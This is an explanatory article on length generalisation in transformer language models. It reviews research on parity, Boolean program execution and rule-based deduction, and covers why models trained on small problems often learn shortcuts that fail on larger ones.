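# Length generalisation in transformer language models: whether reasoning learned on few conditions transfers to many more

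## What it means to train on few conditions and test on many

Length generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to solve problems larger than any in its training data. Researchers study it mostly in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and mostly on reasoning tasks such as deduction, arithmetic, route-finding and running a program. A person who can add three-digit numbers by the school method can also add thirty-digit numbers, because the method does not depend on the number of digits. A transformer trained on small problems may learn such a method, or it may learn a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on small problems without the intended reasoning and fails on larger ones. Tests on larger problems are needed to tell the two apart.

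Length generalisation matters in practice because long training examples are scarce. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, pointed out that real collections of proofs and worked mathematics problems contain many short items and few long ones. A model that cannot apply what it learns from short items to longer ones has to learn the long cases from those few examples. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, formally define the setup as training a model on inputs of length up to some limit L and testing it on inputs longer than L. The training range is the set of sizes that occur in the training data. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which measure of length to use.

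### Conditions, steps and tokens

A condition is any item stated in a reasoning problem that the answer may depend on, such as a fact, a rule, a quantity, a clue or a number to be added. For example, this problem has four conditions, one fact and three rules: "The box is red. If the box is red, it is heavy. If it is heavy, it is old. If it is old, it is locked. Is the box locked?"

The breadth of this problem is the number of conditions it states, including any the answer does not need, which here is four. Its depth is the number of reasoning steps that must follow one another, which here is three: red to heavy, heavy to old, and old to locked. Its length in tokens is the number of words, word fragments and punctuation marks that the model's software splits the text into.

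There are two ways to enlarge the problem from three rules to twelve. One is to add nine distractors, which are conditions that do not affect the answer, such as "if the box is green, it is wet". The other is to lengthen the chain, so that it takes twelve deductions to conclude that the box is locked.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, three rules | 4 | 3 | short |
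| Nine distractors added | 13 | 3 | about three times as many |
| Chain of twelve rules | 13 | 12 | about three times as many |

"Trained on three rules, tested on twelve" describes both enlarged versions, but the tasks differ. In the version with distractors, the model must find the same three rules among twelve. The long chain requires four times as many deductions, and it also has more rules to search and a longer text to read. Failure on the long chain therefore doesn't by itself show that depth was the cause. If the model handles the distractors but fails on the chain, depth is the likely cause.

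The number of tokens can also grow on its own, for instance when every rule is wordier. Depth depends on the method of solution as well as on the problem. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in sequence, while adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, takes three rounds. This difference matters for transformers because they do much of their computation in parallel. In tests on small Boolean programs, Anil and colleagues found that the longest chain of dependencies predicted difficulty better than the number of operations did.

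### How a transformer works through a problem

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to move information between tokens. Attention compares tokens by content, so designers usually supply token order separately, through a positional encoding. A learned absolute encoding adds one trained vector for position 1, another for position 2, and so on. A rotary encoding rotates the vectors by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison of two tokens depends on the distance between them.

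In an attention step, each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values. In the box problem, the tokens of the question might give most of their weight to the rule that ends in "locked", and in a later layer to the rule that ends in "old".

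A transformer's number of layers is fixed when the model is built. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), explains that this also fixes the amount of sequential computation in one pass through the layers, however large the problem. A model that answers directly has only one pass before it answers. A model that writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer, gets another pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use the text so far. The survey cites a proof that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate steps can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. In principle, then, fixed depth is not a barrier if the model can write enough steps.

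### How size alone can break a trained model

Adding conditions makes the input longer, so some tokens sit at positions that never occurred in training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated this effect in a single-layer model trained to copy the token just before the last one. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens. With learned absolute positions, the model was perfect in that range but fell to about 7% beyond it, where guessing would give 5%. No training example uses the vector for position 20, for instance, so training never fits that vector to the task. Stretching or rescaling the table of trained positions afterwards did not help. With a rotary encoding, the same model still scored 83% at 48 tokens, because the task depends on a distance of one token, which did occur in training.

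Researchers often summarise such results with an extrapolation factor, which is the largest size solved at a stated accuracy divided by the largest size in training. For the rotary model, the factor is at least 3 at an accuracy threshold of 80% but below 3 at 90%, so it means little unless the threshold is given. Methods for handling positions not seen in training have come largely from work on addition.

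Softmax causes trouble of its own even where the positions are harmless. Suppose the right item's score exceeds that of every rival by a margin m. Among n items its weight is then

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−m)).

With a margin of 5, the right item gets about 94% of the attention weight among 10 items, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. Its share falls only because there are more items, as its score stays the same. At 13% it still outweighs any other single item by a factor of about 148, but attention outputs a weighted average, and 87% of the weight is now on irrelevant items. Restoring the right item's share to 94% among 1,000 items would take a margin of about 9.7. In general, the margin must grow with the logarithm of the number of items to keep that share constant, and training on small problems does little to push a model towards so wide a margin.

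This dilution is unavoidable in the standard design. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if a transformer has a finite vocabulary, its attention scores stay within fixed bounds, and every item's weight must then shrink towards zero as items are added. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's Gemma language models on a text of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, with wide variation between attention heads, so a margin of 5 is, if anything, generous. The proof concerns the limit and does not establish the size at which a given model starts to give wrong answers. Dilution matters when the answer depends on a few particular items, such as the largest number in a list, and much less when the answer is itself a kind of average.

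Mohsenvand (2026), *Attention at Absolute Zero*, gives the clearest example of how much damage dilution can do by itself. One network learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16, but its accuracy was 42% on sets of 4,096. Mohsenvand kept the trained weights and replaced the soft weighting with a hard one, in which only the top-scoring candidates count. Accuracy rose to at least 99.96% at every size, so the network had learned the right comparisons, but averaging had diluted their effect. Hard weighting worked because this network compared priorities explicitly. Ordinary softmax networks trained on the same task had small errors in their scores, a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors did no harm among 16 items, but among thousands they decided which item scored highest, and hard weighting cannot help when that item is the wrong one.

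The fixed number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can follow in a single pass. The limit is looser than one step per layer, because a layer can join many pairs of rules at once. While one token combines rules 1 and 2, another combines rules 3 and 4, and the next layer joins the results. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated that under idealised rules for how information moves, L attention layers can follow a chain of between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps, depending on the order in which the text states the links. Three layers can follow three or four steps, which is enough for the small box problem but not for the chain of twelve. Four layers can follow between 7 and 13, so they could solve the twelve-rule version only in some orders. Five layers can follow at least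 15. These are limits on what a sufficiently wide network could do, and a trained network may well do worse. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, are one attempt to raise the limit.

### Errors that accumulate and errors that jump

A chain of thought avoids the cap, but each written step is another chance to make an error. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and no error is ever repaired, a solution of t steps is correct with probability p^t. At 99% per step, that gives 90% over 10 steps, 61% over 50 and 37% over 100. Small differences in p therefore matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to one half, which is about 69 steps at 99% per step and about 693 at 99.9%.

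How fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem also matters. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, needs 2^N − 1 moves for N discs, so ten discs need 1,023 moves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) puts the chance of a flawless ten-disc solution at about 36% if one move in a thousand goes wrong.

The formula p^t is a baseline for comparison more than a description of how models behave. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a table of numbers and asked them to keep a running total, with one look-up per turn and no written reasoning. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers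 planted more errors in the history, accuracy on later turns fell, though models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better than p^t.

Accumulated errors are different from a failure at the edge of the training range. Under a constant error rate of 1% per step, accuracy is 82% at 20 steps and 81% at 21. If a model trained on up to 20 steps scores 82% at 20 and close to chance at 21, accumulated errors cannot explain the drop. Anil and colleagues saw both patterns in a task that involved determining whether a count is even or odd. A large model given worked examples in its prompt made errors at a roughly constant rate per step. Models fine-tuned to write out the steps, but given no examples in the prompt, made abruptly more errors once the input was longer than in training, even in early steps that they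 had been trained on many times with shorter inputs. A smooth decline calls for more reliable steps, while an abrupt one suggests that the model never learned a procedure that works at the new length.

### What a sound test needs

Training and test problems must be split by size, with no problem above a set limit in the training data. Researchers can easily guarantee this for a small model they train from scratch, but usually not for a commercial language model, because outsiders cannot inspect its training data. Experiments on commercial models can show how accuracy falls as problems grow, but not the largest problem size in the training data.

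The experimenter also has to hold other measures of size constant, or at least vary them separately. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) first used problems in which every rule was needed for the proof, so depth and text length rose together, with a correlation of 0.97. A regression on those results attributed nearly all of the decline in accuracy to length rather than depth. They then separated the two by asking questions of different depths about the same text, and found that their effects were comparable. Averaged over four models, accuracy on questions needing no deduction was 99% in a text of 133 tokens and 86% in one of about 2,600. In the longer text, it fell to 68% when the question needed ten steps.

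*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles with independent settings for the number of statements, the share of them that concern the person in the question, and the complexity of each statement. Adding statements without changing the share also lengthens the chain of updates. If the share stays at one half while the statements go from 20 to 100, the relevant ones go from 10 to 50. Adding only distractors would require lowering the share to a tenth.

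Testing one trained model is not enough either, because models that perform equally well within the training range can perform differently outside it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained 100 small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. All of them sorted lists of that length perfectly. In 26% of them, both attention layers did part of the sorting, and these models also sorted longer lists, while the rest relied on one layer and did not. An experiment with a single model could therefore have found either success or failure. The one-layer models failed partly because longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close in value, which were rare in training and which those models handled badly. Making a problem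 larger can thus also change the kind of input a model has to handle.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) give a good example of this procedure in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They train on sizes 8 to 32, test up to 256, and repeat every configuration with five seeds, three model sizes and nine positional encodings. They count a task as solved at a given size if at least one trained model scores above 90% at every test size up to that size. Because one run is enough, the criterion shows that a transformer can learn the task in a way that generalises to larger sizes, but not how often it will do so.

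Their 90% is a rescaled figure, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy expected from guessing, so guessing scores zero. On a yes-or-no question, a raw 70% becomes 40%. The balance of provable and unprovable statements in the test matters just as much. At depth 22, the hardest level in the study by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was 91% on the unprovable statements alone but 47% on the full set, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

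## Parity and Boolean programs: larger models did no better

Much of the later research on length generalisation starts from experiments that Anil and colleagues published in 2022, though the models they used are now outdated. They took LaMDA, a family of Google language models trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on short examples of two simple tasks. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at solving longer examples, and the researchers spent most of the study trying to find out why.

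### The two tasks

Parity asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The string 0 1 1 0 1 contains three, so its parity is odd. One method that works at any length is to start with "even", read from left to right, and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1. Each bit is a condition, and none is a distractor, because changing any single bit changes the answer. A longer string has more conditions and more tokens, and this method takes more steps to solve it.

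The second task is to run a small Python program in which every variable is true or false:

```
a = True
b = False
b = not b
a = a and b
a = not a
print(a)
```

The third line makes b true, the fourth leaves a true and the fifth makes it false, so the program prints False. In the "chain-like" version of the task, almost every line affects the answer, and adding lines lengthens the chain of reasoning. A "diverse" version has more variables and more kinds of operation, including lines that simply set a variable to true or false. A long program in this version therefore does not necessarily contain a long chain.

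### A model 260 times larger failed in the same way

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters to give direct answers. For parity, they trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested on 3 to 40 (their appendix gives the training range as 3 to 20). For chain-like programs, they trained on 3 to 8 lines and tested on 3 to 19. All four models were perfect or nearly perfect within the training range, but their accuracy fell quickly beyond it, and model size made little difference there.

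The result on programs is worse than the raw accuracy suggests, because a model can often guess the output without running the program. For example, "a and b" is false for three of the four possible inputs, so a program that ends with such a line is more likely to print False. To measure how much such cues help, the researchers also trained models on programs with their lines shuffled, which made it impossible to learn step-by-step execution. On programs longer than those in training, these models did about as well as models trained on intact programs.

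### Counting the ones instead of tracking parity

In the parity test, the number of tokens and the number of ones grew together. To separate them, Anil and colleagues fixed every string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. They trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and at chance outside it, even though training had covered every position in the string.

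The failure makes more sense if the model counts the 1s and looks up the answer for that count than if it switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1, since a model that switched should have coped with a few more 1s. Attention makes counting easy: if a token attends equally to all 30 bits, the average it receives is k/30, where k is the number of 1s. Later layers then only have to learn that 10/30 means even, 11/30 means odd, and so on for the eleven counts in training. Nothing in the training data determines the answer for 21/30. The errors fit this account, because outside the training range the models tended to give one fixed answer to strings with many 1s and another to strings with few, so their accuracy swung between nearly 100% and 0% as the count went up by one.

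Counting also explains why the first parity test looked less severe. A random string of 24 bits has about 12 ones, which is a common count in strings of up to 21 bits. A random string of 40 bits has about 20 ones, which strings of up to 21 bits almost never have. A model that relies on counting would therefore get worse gradually as strings grow, and could seem to generalise a little without having learned to track parity.

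Anil and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the errors alone, but later work has supported their inference. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The models could handle longer strings, but not strings with more ones than they had seen in training. The researchers also built a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights, and used it to make a network that tracks parity from left to right, one bit per layer. This network made no errors on the test strings. When they trained part of such a network on the program's intermediate states instead of on answers alone, it handled the longer strings too.

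The architecture can therefore represent a correct method, but ordinary training on answers does not find it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that four layers are enough to compute parity for strings of any length, so a correct method does not need a layer for every bit. The formal theories of length generalisation try to explain why training misses such solutions.

### Long programs were easier than deep ones

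Anil and colleagues trained a model with 255 million parameters on the diverse programs with up to 16 lines and tested it on those with up to 32. They represented each program as a graph linking each variable to the variables it is computed from, and defined the program's depth as the length of the longest chain leading to the printed variable. In the example above, that chain runs through the last three assignments.

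Two observations support the finding that depth predicts difficulty better than the number of operations. Among programs with 20 operations, five more than the longest in training, accuracy at each depth was roughly the same as before. The model also learned shallow programs first during training, even when they were long. This suggests that it worked out many lines in parallel rather than executing them in order. More conditions did little harm as long as the depth was familiar. The failure on chain-like programs fits this pattern, but lines and depth grew together in those programs, so that test could not separate their effects.

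Later work shows that a transformer answering directly can sometimes handle deeper programs than those it was trained on. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs of 16 assignments, such as "b = 8" and "q = b", each followed by a question about one variable whose value was at most four links away. The model remained accurate on chains of up to 13 links, and on programs of up to 25 lines, provided the answer did not come from the very beginning of the program. This does not contradict Anil's result, because each link here only copies a value, whereas Anil's programs also combine values.

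The model in that experiment learned a method that generalises to other program lengths, but it also kept an earlier shortcut that works poorly outside a narrow range. For a long stretch of training, it scored 56%, mostly by returning the number on the first or second line, which is often right because long chains tend to start there. It later learned to follow the links, and its accuracy within the training range rose above 99.9%. But it still used the old rule when the answer was on the first line, and in those cases its accuracy dropped sharply on programs of fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

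### Equal scores in training, different results beyond it

Anil and colleagues also trained the same model on the same parity data with six combinations of learning rate (which controls how much each update changes the weights) and batch size (the number of examples per update). All six runs reached about the same loss, the measure of error that training minimises, on strings within the training range. Their accuracy on longer strings differed widely, and larger learning rates generally did best. The loss on short strings therefore gave a developer no reason to prefer one run over another.

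In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on parity with strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings within that range, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. Loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a model that is right more often can still have a higher loss if it is very confident in its wrong answers. Loss is therefore a poor way to choose a model even when it is measured on long strings, and accuracy has to be measured directly.

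### Why writing out the steps did not help

Models fine-tuned to write a chain of thought still failed on longer problems, as models that answered directly had, even though each step was easy. For parity, Anil and colleagues had the model write the parity so far after each bit. For the input 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, it writes 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, and the last digit is the answer. For programs, the model copied each line and added the variable's new value as a comment.

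Two possible causes of the failures involved length alone. LaMDA adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens, and long strings include distances that did not occur in training. The model also learns when to stop writing, and might stop too early. To test both, the researchers added dummy tokens so that every problem had the same total length and each bit was always the same distance from the step that used it. This helped, but large failures remained, so unfamiliar distances and early stopping cannot be the whole explanation.

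Anil and colleagues then hid the tokens that the current step did not need. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0. The next step needs only the fourth bit and the last written digit, so the model receives x x x 1 x and x x 0. Models trained and tested in this way generalised perfectly to longer strings. Hiding only the unneeded input bits helped more than hiding only the unneeded written digits. The researchers concluded that distractors, meaning any tokens irrelevant to the current step, were the main cause of failure. An input bit can be a distractor at one step even though every bit in a parity problem matters to the final answer.

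Hiding all the other bits removes a distraction, but it also shows the model exactly where to look, which could also explain this result. Later work suggests that showing the model where to look may be enough. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) used the same written steps with nothing hidden, but gave each bit and its matching step the same position number so that the model could find the right bit. This led to near-perfect accuracy on strings of up to 100 bits.

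The broader claim that fine-tuning on written steps fails to generalise therefore does not hold, although the original format still fails in many settings. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), a standard chain of thought for parity failed on longer strings, but a redesigned one worked at twice the training length.

### A few worked examples in the prompt

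In 2022, Anil and colleagues found one approach that did work. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin that starts heads up. In each sentence a named person either flips it or doesn't, and the question is whether it is still heads up at the end. Without any fine-tuning, they prompted a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model with a few short problems whose solutions were written out in steps. The model followed the same pattern on problems with as many as 20 flips, with accuracy well above chance. Examples without written steps did not have this effect.

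Fine-tuning the model with such examples in the prompt further improved its results on the coin problem, for both short and long sequences, but on Boolean programs the examples made little difference to how well it generalised. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning can strengthen a skill the model already has from its general training, but that a skill learned only during fine-tuning remains limited to the lengths in the training data. To test this, they wrote the coin problem in an artificial format that the original model handled badly. Fine-tuning with examples then failed on longer problems, which supports their explanation but does not prove it.

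The wording of the coin problem may also have helped the model find the next flip by matching text. Every flip has a number and a name, and the written solution repeats both, as in "(3) After Ward flips, coin becomes heads". A string of zeros and ones has no such labels, and finding the right bit was the difficulty in the masking experiment.

### What later work says about scale

The finding that scale did not help applied only to fine-tuning. In the same study, larger models did better when the prompt contained worked examples with written steps. Later experiments have also found benefits from size. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. They did not train the models on the task, so this is evidence about how reliably a model carries out steps it already knows. It does not show whether fine-tuning teaches a method that extends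 to longer problems.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) come closer to the original question in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating each setting with hundreds of random seeds. Single-layer models were perfect within the training range but never generalised beyond it, however wide they were. Above a certain size, the runs split into successes and failures, and the share of successes rose as models grew. A comparison based on one run per size could therefore miss the trend. The task format included labels that marked matching digits, so the experiment does not show that size alone would have made the parity models generalise.

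Writing out steps has made a larger difference than model size. When Sinha and colleagues asked for several additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without a chain of thought, while R1, a version trained to reason at length, managed more than 100. Models much larger than LaMDA were still unreliable when they answered directly. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested the OpenAI model on every possible string of each length. It made no parity errors up to four bits, but wrongly answered "odd" for 11000. One mistake among the 32 five-bit strings is enough to fail this test, so failing does not mean that the model was usually wrong at that length.

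## Deduction from facts and rules: more rules versus longer chains

Problems made of facts and if-then rules, like the earlier one about the box, let researchers vary the number of rules and the length of the proof separately. Parity doesn't allow this, because every added condition means more work. Small transformers that answer directly have done well on problems about twice as large as those in training, as long as the proofs were no deeper. Deeper proofs were harder, though a chain of thought usually helped.

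### Forward chaining

Each problem states some facts and rules and asks whether something follows from them:

```
Facts:  Ann is calm. Ann is young.
Rule 1: If Ann is calm and young, she is brave.
Rule 2: If Ann is brave, she is proud.
Rule 3: If Ann is proud and young, she is loud.
Rule 4: If Ann is tall, she is loud.
Rule 5: If Ann is tall, she is rich.
Question: Is Ann loud?
```

The standard method is forward chaining. The solver starts with the facts and looks for rules whose premises (the parts after "if") it has already established. It adds the conclusions of those rules to the facts and then goes through the rules again. Here the first pass adds "brave", the second "proud" and the third "loud", so the answer is yes. A fourth pass adds nothing. The solver needs that fourth pass to answer no to "Is Ann rich?", because only then is it clear that nothing makes Ann tall.

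The problem has seven conditions and a depth of three, and rules 4 and 5 are distractors. One pass can check all the rules at once, so a hundred more rules about tall people would lengthen the text without adding a pass. Papers on these problems often measure size by the number of predicates, statements that can be true or false, such as "Ann is brave", and the numbers of facts and rules usually rise in proportion to it.

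### Early success and the shortcut behind it

An early result suggested that transformers could learn this kind of deduction and extend it to deeper proofs. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to give direct true-or-false answers, and called the resulting models RuleTakers. A model trained on questions of depth 3 or less scored 97.6% at depth 5, but one trained on depth 2 or less scored 71% at depth 3 and 37% at depth 5. At a threshold of 95%, the extrapolation factor is therefore at least 1.7 for the first model and only 1 for the second. Only depth exceeded the training range, since all the problems had 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules.

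Clark and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from problems that the model had solved. When the proof depended on the missing sentence, the conclusion no longer followed, so the model's answer should have changed from true to false. It did so only 81% of the time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found reason to doubt that such models had learned deduction at all. Their test, SimpleLogic, has problems with 5 to 30 predicates, up to 120 rules and depths of 0 to 6. They first set the weights of BERT, a pretrained model similar to RoBERTa, by hand so that each layer carries out one pass of forward chaining. This 12-layer network solved every problem up to depth 10, so the architecture does not prevent BERT from solving these problems by deduction.

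They then trained BERT on random problems generated in two ways. The "rule-priority" method draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "label-priority" method first decides which predicates are true and then draws rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the set. A model trained on rule-priority problems scored 95.5% at depth 6 on new problems of the same kind, but 57.3% on label-priority problems. The test problems were in the same size range as the training problems, so the drop was not a failure of length generalisation. Forward chaining works equally well on both kinds of problem, so the model must have learned something other than forward chaining.

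The model had learned, in part, to use the number of rules as a hint. Adding a rule can make a predicate provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable predicates. The answer was yes for half of the rule-priority problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data to remove this hint for up to 80 rules, accuracy at depth 6 on label-priority problems rose from 57% to 68%.

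Many other hints remain, and combinations of them are stronger hints than single ones. The answer was yes for 91% of the problems with 15 facts, and for 99% of those that also had 58 rules and a certain average rule length. To balance that one combination, the researchers would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems.

This shortcut is a particular danger in tests of length generalisation, because larger problems have more rules. A model that associates many rules with "yes" will output "yes" for most large problems. It will also score well if the large test problems come from the same generator and the answers are unbalanced.

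In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to how models are trained. Training minimises the average error on problems like those in the training data, and a shortcut that fails only on rare problems adds little to that error. They argue that the goal for deduction should be correctness on every valid input. They also prove that even very simple classifiers tend to learn shortcuts unless the data and the learning method closely suit the task or the number of examples is enormous.

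### Three ways to discourage shortcuts

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, adapted the data and training method to the task, then tested more predicates and greater depth separately. They trained small transformers from scratch on rule-priority problems with up to 30 predicates and depths of up to 6. The tests went up to 60 predicates and depth 12, and included label-priority problems. Before they balanced the data by depth, problems in the smaller range had an average of 35 rules and a maximum of 120, while those in the larger range had an average of 65 and a maximum of 240.

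Earlier work had measured the depth of unprovable questions by searching backwards from the question. The data looked balanced by that measure, but forward chaining ran out of new conclusions after very few passes on most unprovable questions, so a model could use the number of passes to guess the answer. Vompa and Tammet removed this hint by counting forward-chaining passes for both provable and unprovable questions and using equal numbers of each at every depth.

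They also made three larger changes. The first was to pair each problem with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. In the example about Ann, replacing rule 2 with "If Ann is rich, she is proud" leaves the number of rules unchanged and keeps "proud" as a conclusion, but nothing now makes Ann proud, so "loud" no longer follows. In the rule-priority data, adding these pairs cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. Some hints remained but were weaker. For example, the correlation between the answer and the number of rules that conclude the predicate in question fell from 0.49 to 0.13.

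The second change was to let every token in the problem statement attend to every other. In most language models a token attends only to earlier ones, so if rule 2 came before rule 1 in the text, rule 2's tokens could not attend to rule 1, which makes Ann brave. With two-way attention, the order of the rules matters much less.

The third was to train the same model to produce both a direct answer and a chain of thought, written as a forward-chaining proof, after each problem statement. Neither could attend to the other, so training on the proofs could improve the direct answers only through the weights that the two tasks share.

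### What each change contributed

Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models with every combination of these changes, both with and without feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). The table shows the average effect of each change on accuracy on label-priority problems, in percentage points.

| Change | Up to 30 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 30 predicates, depth 7–12 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 7–12 |
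|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answers** | | | | |
| Joint training | +18.9 | +5.3 | +15.4 | +0.6 |
| Two-way attention | +8.4 | +2.8 | +7.1 | +1.0 |
| Paired problems, with joint training | +7.1 | +9.2 | +7.9 | +7.8 |
| Paired problems, without joint training | −0.6 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +7.8 |
| **Chain of thought** | | | | |
| Joint training | −0.8 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Two-way attention | +6.0 | +5.7 | +6.0 | 0.0 |
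| Paired problems | +3.7 | +7.1 | +4.3 | +5.1 |

Joint training improved direct answers the most. At depths covered in training, it helped almost as much on larger problems as on smaller ones, but it helped far less at greater depths. Feed-forward blocks made no consistent difference.

The 7.8-point gain from paired problems in the hardest column is less impressive than it looks, because the pairs seem mainly to have removed a misleading hint. Without any of the changes, the model scored 45% there, which is worse than guessing and suggests that its shortcuts favoured wrong answers. With all three changes, it reached 55%.

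Adding paired problems could also lower accuracy. When pairs were the only change to a model that gave direct answers, its accuracy on rule-priority problems like those in training fell from 88% to 56%. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on shortcuts has little left to learn from once they are gone. Joint training gave it something else to learn from, and with all three changes accuracy on these problems was 98%. The benefit of pairs did not come from the extra data. When the researchers halved the number of original problems to compensate, accuracy on label-priority problems in the training range still rose from 77% to 85%.

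### From 8 to 128 layers

With all three changes in place, Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. The accuracies below are percentages, again for label-priority problems.

| Model | Up to 30 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 30 predicates, depth 7–12 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, direct answer | 85.7 | 62.7 | 80.9 | 55.4 |
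| 8 layers, chain of thought | 97.4 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 60.8 |
| 128 layers, direct answer | 100.0 | 93.2 | 98.9 | 78.0 |
| 128 layers, chain of thought | 99.9 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 83.0 |

Within the trained depth, the 128-layer model's direct answers were almost as accurate on problems with up to 60 predicates as on those with up to 30. This comparison slightly overstates how well the model handles larger problems, because the first test set included problems with 5 to 60 predicates, many of them no larger than those in training. But even if only half of the problems in that set were larger than those in training, and all the errors fell on that half, the model would have solved about 98% of the larger problems.

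Direct answers were slightly more accurate than chains of thought on these larger problems. This is probably because a chain of thought records each new conclusion, including irrelevant ones, so it gets longer with more facts and rules, even at the same depth. A direct answer uses the same number of layers however many rules there are.

On deeper problems, models did better with chains of thought than with direct answers. On problems with up to 30 predicates, the difference was 24 points with 8 layers and 5 points with 128 layers. The 8-layer model may have been weak because it had too few layers for twelve passes at one pass per layer. But the 16-layer model had enough layers and still scored only 60% with direct answers, so having room for the extra passes was not enough for the model to learn to make them.

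Chains of thought did not always outperform direct answers at greater depth. On rule-priority problems with up to 60 predicates and depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer model scored 89% with direct answers and 81% with a chain of thought. Adding layers did not always improve accuracy either. On label-priority problems of the same depths with up to 30 predicates, direct accuracy was 82% with 64 layers, 78% with 96 and 93% with 128. Vompa and Tammet report one figure for each number of layers, so part of the rise from 96 to 128 layers may be due to chance.

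Other ways of enlarging the model did not have the same effect. Eight-layer models with more attention heads never exceeded 93% direct accuracy on label-priority problems in the training range. Extra layers did not help without joint training. A 32-layer model trained only on direct answers scored 62%, compared with 66% for an eight-layer model. Applying a single layer eight times improved direct answers within the trained depth but not beyond it.

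The effect of proof depth also depends on how many premises each rule has. A network can follow a chain with fewer layers than steps by joining rules in pairs. This works well when each rule has one premise, but joining two rules with three premises each can give a rule with five, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. On proofs of depth 5, a two-layer model scored 84% when all rules had one premise and 60% when all had three, while an eight-layer model scored 98% and 90%. Vompa and Tammet examined an eight-layer model and found that the right answer emerged in early layers for one-premise rules. For three-premise rules, it emerged only after about as many layers as there were steps in the proof.

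The researchers acknowledge that this does not explain why direct answers needed 48 layers to match chains of thought reliably on label-priority problems with up to 30 predicates. A model making one pass per layer would need only six layers for depth 6. The models may be mixing the two methods.

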